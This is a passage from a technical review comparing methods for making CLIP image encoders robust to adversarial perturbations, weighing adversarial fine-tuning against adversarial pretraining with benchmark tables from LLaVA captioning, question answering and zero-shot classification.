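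This loss also protects clean images, because the attacker's allowed perturbations include making no change. The worst-case distance is therefore at least the distance between the new and old features of the clean image, so minimising the loss keeps the new features of both clean and perturbed images close to the clean image's old features. A projection layer trained on the old features then receives nearly the same input as before. FARE also preserves the length of the feature vector, which matters for LLaVA. TeCoA's loss depends only on the vector's direction, so it can leave the length badly distorted.

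The same closeness preserves zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any caption t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x), \psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2$$

For example, if an image's original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.1, its similarity to any caption can change by at most 0.02. The result holds for captions not used in training, a guarantee TeCoA lacks. But it is useful only when the features stay close to the originals, and the proof doesn't establish how close they will stay on images unlike the training set.

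Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to train encoders on ImageNet at two budgets, then put them into an otherwise unchanged LLaVA-1.5. The table's LLaVA columns give the average of two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies, and its classification columns give average accuracy on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder (training budget) | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | Classification, clean | Classification, 2/255 | Classification, 4/255 |
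|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearest inside LLaVA, where it keeps much more of the clean performance and is also more robust. In classification, its main advantage is on clean images, and TeCoA is more robust to attacks at 4/255 when both models are trained at 2/255.

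FARE protects LLaVA well against attacks that try to make it output a chosen sentence. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attacks at 4/255 succeeded, using 10,000 steps each. None succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and 2% succeeded against the one trained at 2/255. TeCoA's 4/255 encoder also blocked every attack, but LLaVA's captions were less accurate with it.

The drop-in encoders do, however, reduce performance on some tasks. With the 4/255 encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. It also became more prone to describing objects that weren't there, which lowered its score on a test of this from 84.5 to 76.3. Classification accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. The encoder trained at 2/255 lost less on all three, so deployers who are mainly worried about subtle attacks may prefer it.

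### Limiting how far clean features can move

FARE controls the movement of clean features only indirectly, through the worst case. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that this works poorly with large training budgets, because clean accuracy drops sharply in the first steps of training and doesn't fully recover. Adding a penalty for moving clean features improved clean accuracy, but each gain came with a large loss of robustness.

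LORE replaces the penalty with a limit. It minimises the same loss as FARE, subject to the condition that

$$\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\big\|\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

for almost every clean image x. The developer chooses ρ, which sets how far the features may move relative to their original length. To enforce the limit, Khodabandeh and colleagues multiply any excess by a weight λ(x) and add it to the loss. A small neural network sets this weight separately for each image. After every five updates to the encoder, the network gets one update, which raises the weight where features have moved too far and lowers it where they have room to spare. With a single weight for all images, the limit would hold only on average, and some images could drift a long way.

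The benefit grows with the training budget. The table shows average accuracy on 13 datasets for a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, the encoder scored 64.0% on clean images.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, attacked at 2/255 | LORE, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
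| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% |

Adding the restriction improves robustness even though the unrestricted problem allows every solution that the restricted one does. Khodabandeh and colleagues think the restriction steers training away from poor solutions that FARE gets stuck in early on. The accuracy figures support LORE better than its theoretical guarantee that similarity to any caption changes by at most 2√ρ. Most of these models used a ρ of 0.1, which permits a change of up to 0.63, often much more than the difference between competing captions.

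LORE also worked on DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions, so developers can use this kind of fine-tuning on encoders outside the CLIP family. After fine-tuning at 8/255, the larger of the two DINOv2 versions tested kept 80.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet with LORE and 69.4% with FARE. But Khodabandeh and colleagues note that the method relies on a high-quality pretrained model, because the original features are the only reference it trains against.

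### Learning from the language model's answers

In LLaVA, the encoder's features matter only for the text the model writes from them. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the encoder on the language model's answers. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a language model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

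AdPO creates these pairs without human labels. It attacks an image by moving its features away from the originals, as FARE does, then asks the model to describe both versions. The description of the clean image, y_w, becomes the preferred answer, and the description of the attacked image, y_l, becomes the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

$$L_P = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x+\delta)}\right)$$

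where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when shown image x, π₀ is the same for the frozen copy, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. This makes the model more likely to describe clean images well and less likely to repeat its mistakes on attacked ones. It doesn't teach the model what to write about an attacked image instead. A second term fills the gap by training the model to give the clean description when it sees the attacked image:

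$$L_A = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta)$$

The gradients pass through the language model, but only the vision encoder changes. Running a full-size LLaVA for every update would take a lot of compute, so Liu, Gui and colleagues trained with a language model of 450 million parameters. They then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, whose language models are many times larger.

The transfer worked well for captioning. At a training budget of 4/255, LLaVA scored 109.2 CIDEr on clean COCO images with AdPO's encoder and 102.4 with FARE's. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 47.8 with AdPO's and 40.9 with FARE's. OpenFlamingo scored about three points higher with AdPO's encoder on both clean and attacked images. Gains in question answering were smaller and less consistent. On questions about text in images, for example, AdPO scored 10.1% under attack and FARE 10.9%. This pattern makes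 sense because AdPO trains the encoder on descriptions rather than on answers to specific questions. The FARE scores are those Schlarmann and colleagues published, so the two encoders may have been tested on different random samples of images.

### Adding captions to FARE

FARE, LORE and AdPO need no human labels or captions, so developers can use any collection of images. Captions may still be useful, since they indicate which details of an image matter. QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses a vision-language model to write detailed descriptions of the training images in place of bare class names.

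Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT), combines captions with FARE's loss. For each attacked image, it finds the wrong caption in the batch that currently matches best, t⁻, and compares it with the right caption, t⁺:

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

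The first term reaches zero once the right caption's cosine similarity exceeds that of the closest wrong caption by 0.2. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the worst-matching caption instead, average robust accuracy in classification fell from 38.9% to 0.2%, because the right caption could reach the 0.2 margin with almost no training.

They trained DAFT on COCO's captioned photographs and retrained FARE on the same images for comparison. Both used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets, four question-answering datasets and 11 classification datasets.

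| Task | FARE, clean | DAFT, clean | FARE, attacked at 4/255 | DAFT, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 82.7 | 80.8 | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Question answering | 48.1% | 47.5% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Classification | 58.3% | 57.4% | 21.6% | 23.0% |

DAFT is slightly more robust than FARE on every task but slightly worse on clean images, so it mostly trades a little more clean performance for robustness. Most of its robustness comes from the FARE term. Under attacks at 2/255, average classification accuracy was 37.7% with that term alone, 33.7% with captions alone and 38.9% with both. Replacing the captions with COCO's category labels lowered accuracy to 26.5%, which is worse than using the FARE term without any text.

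Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on captions alone still overfits. But limited computing resources led them to use COCO, which they describe as smaller than ImageNet. Caption-only training may need a wider range of images to work.

### Fine-tuning on the web

*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, from April 2026, tests this with a method called AdvFLYP. It fine-tunes CLIP on one million image–caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. This is slightly fewer than the number of images in ImageNet, to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair. Training uses CLIP's own contrastive loss in batches of 256 pairs. The attack perturbs the whole batch jointly to make matching images to captions as hard as possible.

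The text encoder stays frozen, as in ΔCLIP. When it was also trained, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 39.2% to 35.7%, perhaps because attacks on images don't require changes to the text encoder.

Because web captions are noisy, attacks based on them can badly distort the features. A regularised version of AdvFLYP counters this by adding PMG-AFT's two KL terms and two similar terms that compare features instead of label probabilities. The KL terms mainly improve robustness, while the feature terms mainly preserve clean accuracy.

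The tests use the small ViT-B/32 encoder, with a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy also averaged over three attacks (PGD, AutoAttack and CW).

| Encoder | Fine-tuning data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | None | 62.03% | 2.35% |
| FARE | ImageNet images | 59.45% | 22.08% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet images and labels | 51.35% | 33.00% |
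| PMG-AFT | ImageNet images and labels | 54.25% | 34.87% |
| AdvFLYP | Web images and captions | 54.27% | 35.61% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | Web images and captions | 55.84% | 38.39% |

The plain version of AdvFLYP only just beats PMG-AFT, but the regularised version improves on it by 3.5 points under attack and 1.6 points on clean images. The regularised version still loses about six points of CLIP's clean accuracy and is less robust than PMG-AFT on pets and satellite images. TGA-ZSR, a label-based method also tested in the paper, did well under two of the attacks but scored almost zero under AutoAttack.

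FARE's low robustness in this table is hard to interpret, so the comparison with TeCoA and PMG-AFT is more informative than the one with FARE. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, FARE scored 20.0% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Khodabandeh and colleagues measured 61.0% for a FARE encoder of the same size and training budget, using two of AutoAttack's component attacks. They trained against ten-step attacks, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used two-step attacks, which may explain part of the gap. The FARE encoder in this table also kept the most clean accuracy, so fine-tuning may have changed it less.

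### Why the web data help

PMG-AFT is most robust on ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. Under PGD at 1/255, it scored 39.4% there, compared with 31.2% for regularised AdvFLYP. Its lead disappeared on four other datasets that contain many of the same kinds of object but look different, such as drawings, unusual photographs and objects at odd angles. AdvFLYP averaged 20.6% on these and PMG-AFT 19.7%. On clean images, PMG-AFT beat ordinary CLIP on ImageNet, by 61.7% to 59.8%, but averaged 32.7% on the other four datasets, compared with CLIP's 41.9%. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore give far too favourable an impression of PMG-AFT.

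Some of the harm comes from ImageNet itself, not from attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also reports an experiment with ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean images. Average accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5% with ImageNet images, but was 62.1% with web images and their captions.

An experiment in the paper also helps to separate the effect of narrow data from that of the wrong task. A vision-language model described every ImageNet image, and regularised AdvFLYP trained on these images and descriptions instead of web data. The resulting encoder averaged 36.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT, which trained on the same images with labels, and 37.7% for AdvFLYP with web data. So about three of the 3.8 points between PMG-AFT and web-trained AdvFLYP were gained without new images. The gain seems to come from the descriptions, because using the contrastive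 loss with ImageNet's class names gave no improvement over earlier methods.

This weakens the argument that a robust encoder has to learn from a very wide range of images. But the web images had noisier captions than the ImageNet ones, so the experiment probably understates how much varied images can help. Even with noisier captions, the web images clearly helped on some subjects. On Stanford Cars, for instance, robust accuracy was 24.6% with web data and 19.3% with captioned ImageNet.

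Accuracy also rose steadily with more web data. Regularised AdvFLYP scored 31.8% under AutoAttack and 53.7% on clean images with 100,000 pairs, and 37.7% and 55.8% with a million. Neither measure had levelled off, and according to the paper, both should keep improving with more data.

### How close this comes to adversarial pretraining

AdvFLYP narrows the gap between the two routes because it effectively resumes CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. It differs from ΔCLIP mainly in starting from a finished image encoder and using much less data. If robustness keeps improving with more web data, a developer could fine-tune on well over a million pairs, and the distinction between long fine-tuning and a second round of pretraining would become fairly arbitrary.

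AdvFLYP therefore comes close to the missing experiment, which would test whether a developer has to train on attacked images from the first step. But it used a much smaller encoder than ΔCLIP and a quarter of the perturbation budget of ΔCLIP's first stage, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. It also doesn't show how far the gains would continue at ΔCLIP's scale of billions of samples.

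AdvFLYP's tests cover only classification. Its contrastive loss and feature terms don't depend on the length of the feature vector, so nothing in the training keeps that length near the original, and the encoder may not work as a drop-in replacement in LLaVA. A developer could retrain the projection layer to fit the new encoder, or add FARE's loss to preserve the lengths. DAFT already combines FARE's loss with captions, but only on COCO's narrower set of images.

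## Which route keeps more accuracy and robustness in direct comparisons

Two research groups have tested adversarially pretrained encoders and adversarially fine-tuned ones under the same attacks. In both groups' tests, the best pretrained encoders were far more robust than the fine-tuned ones and also did better on ordinary images. It is much less clear that training on attacked images from the start caused this advantage, because these encoders also trained on vastly more images and some were larger.

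### Classifying images

The first comparison appeared in January 2025, in the paper that introduced ΔCLIP. It used two versions of APGD to attack ΔCLIP and the TeCoA and FARE encoders, which were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under attacks at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. This test should favour the fine-tuned encoders, because ΔCLIP did not train on ImageNet. They were still less robust, so overfitting to ImageNet can't be their only weakness.

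The gap is wider on most other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent. TeCoA and FARE were trained at 4/255, and the attacks use the same budget.

| Dataset | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 78.4 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
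| CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 38.0 | 43.8 | 60.0 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 11.8 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| Flowers | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Pets | 76.1 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
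| Average | 47.8 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 56.3 |

On average, ΔCLIP was about as accurate under attack as FARE was on unaltered images. ΔCLIP also kept 77% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for FARE, so its lead doesn't come only from its higher clean accuracy.

The gap is most extreme on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP leads FARE by 75 points under attack. Different web data may explain a little of this gap, because OpenCLIP beats OpenAI's CLIP, from which FARE starts, by 12 points on clean images.

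FARE scores higher under attack only on EuroSAT, 11.1% to 5.0%. Random guessing among the dataset's ten categories would score about 10%, so neither encoder is of much use on it under attack.

Fine-tuning at a smaller budget doesn't close the gap either. A FARE encoder trained at 2/255 averaged 64.1% on clean images from these nine datasets, but only 13.2% under attack at 4/255.

Of the two fine-tuned encoders, TeCoA did better on ImageNet and FARE did better elsewhere in the ΔCLIP developers' tests, though FARE's advantage was almost entirely on clean images. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which combines TeCoA and FARE encoders, also finds that TeCoA is better on ImageNet and FARE is better elsewhere.

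### Captions and questions

The same researchers compared the encoders inside LLaVA, with these results:

| Encoder | COCO, clean (CIDEr) | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
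| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |

LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored almost as well on captioning under attack at 4/255 as LLaVA with FARE did on clean images. It also answered more questions about text correctly under attack than LLaVA with FARE did on clean images.

ΔCLIP scored slightly lower than ordinary CLIP on clean TextVQA questions when both encoders took images of 336 × 336 pixels. It scores higher than the ordinary CLIP in this table, but that encoder takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes small text harder to read.

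Attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence separate the encoders less clearly. At 4/255, none succeeded against LLaVA with any of the three robust encoders, across six target sentences and ten images for each. But the captions LLaVA wrote instead were noticeably worse with the two fine-tuned encoders, averaging 65.2 CIDEr with TeCoA and 80.4 with FARE, compared with 121.1 with ΔCLIP.

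### A comparison at equal size

ΔCLIP's H/14 image encoder has about 632 million parameters, while the L/14 encoder used by TeCoA and FARE has 304 million. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues removed this size difference by testing AdvXLCLIP-L, an adversarially pretrained encoder with the same L/14 design as FARE's. They also retrained FARE at 336 pixels to match AdvXLCLIP-L's resolution.

The comparison includes Sim-CLIP, a fine-tuning method similar to FARE that also trains on ImageNet images without their labels. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attack is a single run of APGD at 8/255.

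| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captioning, clean (CIDEr) | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP-L | None | 100.3 | 5.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% |
| FARE-L | ImageNet, after ordinary pretraining | 87.6 | 39.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| Sim-CLIP-L | ImageNet, after ordinary pretraining | 85.6 | 30.3 | 46.4% | 21.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% |
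| AdvXL-H | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 54.7 | 44.6% | 25.8% |
| AdvXL-G | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 45.8% | 27.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioned web images | 96.1 | 64.1 | 51.9% | 32.5% |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE on all four averages. In captioning, it leads by 8.5 points on clean images and about 25 points under attack. In question answering, it leads by 3.3 and 6.6 percentage points, respectively. This comparison is the best evidence for adversarially pretrained encoders, because neither size nor resolution can explain the difference.

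The two AdvXL encoders provide weaker evidence for robust base models. AdvXL-H has twice as many parameters as FARE's encoder and AdvXL-G has about a billion, yet both did worse than FARE on clean images. AdvXL-H only tied with FARE on questions under this attack, although it did better than FARE under the stronger APGD-Ensemble.

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, found a similar trade-off in scores averaged over two captioning datasets and TextVQA. On clean images, FARE scored 72.9, AdvXL-G 66.6 and AdvXL-H 64.5. Under APGD-Ensemble at 4/255, FARE fell to 21.1, while the AdvXL encoders scored 43.3 and 41.4. A developer who expects few attacks could reasonably have preferred FARE to either AdvXL encoder.

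FARE also did better than AdvXLCLIP-L on one dataset in the 2026 tests, VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Under attack, FARE scored 33.9% and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 30.0%. In the ΔCLIP developers' tests on clean VizWiz images, LLaVA scored 55.4% with FARE, 54.1% with ordinary CLIP and 52.2% with ΔCLIP. One possible reason for FARE's results is that many VizWiz photographs don't show the answer, and the test gives credit for the reply "unanswerable". A model that picks up less from an image may therefore lose fewer points on VizWiz than on other datasets.

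### Captions or scale

Malik and colleagues conclude from their table that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text together is the critical factor, and that scale alone isn't enough. Training an encoder to match attacked images with captions should produce features that a language model can use, but training it to sort images into categories may not. In 2025, they had given a broader explanation, crediting both the amount of adversarial training and the use of CLIP's text encoder during it.

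The poor results of ViT-B/16, which was adversarially trained without captions, don't rule out scale alone as the explanation, though they are presented as evidence against it. The model has roughly 86 million parameters, less than a third as many as AdvXLCLIP-L, and was trained on far fewer images, so it would be expected to do badly even if only scale mattered.

The AdvXL encoders are better evidence because they did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L despite being larger, which rules out parameter count as the main cause. However, they also had captioned pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how an encoder would do after equally large adversarial training without captions.

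ConvNeXt-L, the ImageNet-only encoder that did poorly when Malik and colleagues mapped its features into CLIP's space, is considerably bigger than ViT-B/16. This makes size a less likely explanation. But the test is biased towards AdvXL, which was trained with a CLIP-type text encoder and so should be easier to map into CLIP's space than a classifier trained without captions.

A fair test of the conclusion would need a large encoder trained adversarially on a very large set of labelled images, and the table has none. Captions probably help, because replacing labels with descriptions improved adversarial fine-tuning on the same ImageNet images. But it is too early to say that captions matter more than the amount and variety of images.

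### Describing things that aren't there

Both groups also used the POPE benchmark to test whether robust encoders make LLaVA hallucinate more on unattacked images. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Some questions name absent objects chosen at random, and harder ones name absent objects that are common in general or often appear with the things shown. Performance is measured by an F1 score out of 100, which falls when the model says yes to absent objects or misses ones that are present.

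The first column gives the ΔCLIP developers' results, and the other two come from Malik's group.

| Encoder in LLaVA | January 2025 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| TeCoA | 75.0 | – | – |
| FARE | 77.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | – | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| AdvXL-H | – | 82.0 | – |
| AdvXL-G | – | 82.9 | – |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | – | – | 83.4 |
| ΔCLIP | 84.8 | – | – |

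The results agree closely. LLaVA lost 8 to 12 points with fine-tuned encoders and 1 to 4 with pretrained ones. Even the AdvXL encoders, which did worse than FARE at captioning and answering questions about clean images, did better here.

Fine-tuning probably removed some of the features LLaVA needs to tell what is in a picture. This is a more likely cause of its errors with TeCoA and FARE than low resolution, which the ΔCLIP paper suggested might be part of the problem. In one of that paper's examples, LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE missed two red traffic lights that would be hard to make out at 224 pixels. But the FARE encoder that Malik and colleagues retrained at 336 pixels scored no better on POPE than the 224-pixel version had in the earlier study.

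### How much the other differences matter

The 2026 results also help to judge how much ΔCLIP's lead depends on its size and resolution. Malik and colleagues tested AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of their best encoder with the same H/14 design as ΔCLIP. Under attack at 8/255, it scored 87.8 CIDEr on COCO, compared with 81.0 for AdvXLCLIP-L and 48.6 for FARE. Doubling the encoder's size therefore added about 7 points, far less than the 32-point gap between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE, which are the same size. If size has a similar effect on ΔCLIP, it explains only a modest part of ΔCLIP's lead.

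Resolution seems to matter even less for the comparison with FARE, although higher resolution clearly helps every model read text. On TextVQA, FARE fine-tuning kept about 71% of ordinary CLIP's clean accuracy at 224 pixels in the ΔCLIP developers' tests, and about 72% at 336 pixels in Malik and colleagues' tests.

The treatment of the language model is harder to assess. Schlarmann and colleagues meant FARE as a drop-in replacement, whereas the ΔCLIP developers trained a new LLaVA around their encoder, so the projection layer and language model could adapt to ΔCLIP's features. In 2025, Malik and colleagues named this adaptation one of the two main benefits of their approach. Developers willing to retrain could also get it with a FARE encoder. The 2026 paper is ambiguous about its baselines. It presents the main table as a comparison under standard LLaVA training but elsewhere calls FARE and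 Sim-CLIP plug-and-play methods.

This problem affects only the LLaVA results. Zero-shot classification uses no projection layer or language model, and ΔCLIP's lead over FARE was also very large there. If a LLaVA were trained around each encoder, ΔCLIP would almost certainly keep some advantage, but the captioning gap might shrink.

Attack strength during training also differed, with ΔCLIP finishing at 8/255 and the strongest FARE and TeCoA encoders in the comparison training at 4/255. This gives ΔCLIP some advantage in the scores at 8/255, but its lead is just as clear at 4/255, where the comparison is fairer.

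Neither group tested the newest fine-tuning methods, such as LORE, DAFT and AdvFLYP. Malik and colleagues tested AdPO, which improved on FARE but was similarly weak under APGD-Ensemble. In their developers' tests, AdPO and DAFT raised FARE's captioning scores under attack by only a few points. ΔCLIP led by 47 points on COCO at 4/255, so these improvements would leave most of that gap.

### Early training or more training

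The largest remaining difference is the amount and variety of adversarial training. Counting repeats, ΔCLIP trained on about 2,200 times as many attacked images as FARE, and its images came from the web rather than ImageNet. Malik and colleagues matched the encoders' size but not their training data or computation. Developers can rely on these comparisons to choose between existing encoders, but the comparisons can't separate the benefit of starting adversarial training early from the benefit of training longer on more varied images.

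Malik and colleagues offer another explanation for the weakness of fine-tuned encoders. They argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP can become only so robust because they have to stay close to CLIP's original features. If so, the problem lies in these particular methods rather than in starting adversarial training late. But TeCoA doesn't have this constraint, and it was no more robust than FARE outside ImageNet in tests by ΔCLIP's developers. Both were trained briefly on ImageNet, so the short training and narrow data seem at least as important as the constraint.

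The AdvXL results are also evidence against a simple rule that starting adversarial training earlier is better. The AdvXL encoders had adversarial training from the start but did worse than FARE at captioning and answering questions about clean images, probably because their final round of training was on ImageNet. The data used in the final round may matter as much as how early adversarial training starts.

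### Independent checks

Malik's group did not help build AdvXL or ΔCLIP, so its results are a useful independent check on the general pattern. They are less of a check on ΔCLIP itself, which is not in the group's tables. The group's two papers shouldn't count as two confirmations, because they share several authors and report the same Sim-CLIP scores, to two decimal places, on clean images and under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. The group reports in the 2026 paper that it retrained Sim-CLIP at 336 pixels, but the matching scores suggest it may have reused the earlier ones. FARE's scores differ between the papers, so this doubt doesn't extend to the main comparison.

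FARE's results also vary between papers. At 4/255 on COCO, LLaVA with FARE scored 40.9 CIDEr in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, 52.8 in the ΔCLIP developers' tests and 35.1 in Malik and colleagues' 2025 paper. The three groups used similar attacks but different random samples of images. This 18-point spread is a good reason not to compare scores across papers, but it is much smaller than the best pretrained encoder's lead within each comparison. The ΔCLIP developers also can't have won by running FARE badly, since FARE scored higher in their tests than in its creators'.

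No outside group appears to have published a test of ΔCLIP against fine-tuned encoders, and the Hugging Face page for the smaller ΔCLIP gives no benchmark scores. This model matches the original FARE and TeCoA encoders in size and resolution, so it would be fairly easy for anyone to download all three and compare them on zero-shot classification without training anything.

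## Whether fine-tuning can make an ordinary model robust

FARE makes ordinary CLIP fairly robust through adversarial fine-tuning, which contradicts some researchers' claim that such fine-tuning works only on a model that is already robust. But FARE trains the encoder on its own. The claim is more plausible when a developer adapts a model to a new task or trains a whole LLaVA on attacked images, and the evidence for it comes from these two kinds of experiment.

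### How the claim arose

The claim goes back to three 2023 papers on image classifiers, now mainly of historical interest. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from three starting points. The table shows the resulting classifiers' accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Caltech-256 (objects) | CUB (bird species) | Stanford Dogs (breeds) |
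|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary ImageNet pretraining | 39.9% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial ImageNet pretraining | 48.4% | 26.6% | 19.8% |

In experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model ended up with between two thirds and four fifths of the robust model's accuracy under attack. They called robust pretraining "indispensable", which is stronger than their results support.

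*AutoLoRa* (2023) suggested that fine-tuning for robustness is hard because the weight changes that would help with clean images and those that would help with attacked images can point in different directions, which makes training unstable.

The strongest early evidence came from Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They compared six ways of fine-tuning, from updating every weight to training only the final classification layer. When they trained only the final layer of an ordinary model, it classified less than 5% of images correctly under attack. None of the five methods that leave most weights frozen exceeded 20% accuracy under attack on Caltech-256. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images, was no better than starting from an ordinary ImageNet model.

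But updating every weight worked best when fine-tuning started from an ordinary model, so these results mostly show that a developer can't defend a fragile encoder while keeping its weights frozen. The attack has already changed the features by the time they reach the final layer.

### Failures in LLaVA

Two groups have since tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and both failed. Malik and colleagues used three-step attacks at 4/255 during instruction tuning. They also trained a LLaVA with the adversarially pretrained encoder AdvXLCLIP-L in the same way. The table shows their averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy in percent).

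| Encoder | Instruction tuning | Captioning, clean | Captioning, APGD at 4/255 | Captioning, ensemble at 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, APGD at 4/255 | Questions, ensemble at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Adversarial | 54.8 | 3.3 | <1 | 36.6 | 8.4 | <1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |
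| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the captioning score on clean images and also made the model worse under attack. Adding attacked images to the alignment stage as well raised the clean-image score slightly, to 60.8, but left the model just as defenceless against the ensemble attack.

Malik and colleagues conclude that robust visual features are a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of the whole model. But they kept the encoder frozen in both failed runs, so only the projection layer and language model could adapt. An attack at 4/255 changes ordinary CLIP's features so much that the language model has to produce the right caption from features that suggest a different picture. It may learn to rely less on the image, which would explain why its captions of clean images also got worse. Both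 runs were much like training only the final layer of a classifier, so they don't show what would happen if the encoder were trained too.

When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, they got a "completely crashed model". Their recipe lets the encoder learn slowly during this stage, so if they followed it here, unfreezing the encoder wasn't enough to prevent the failure. But they mention the crash in a single sentence, without scores, and their recipe uses attacks at the full 4/255 or 8/255. Neither group tried starting with weaker attacks.

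### Starting with weak attacks

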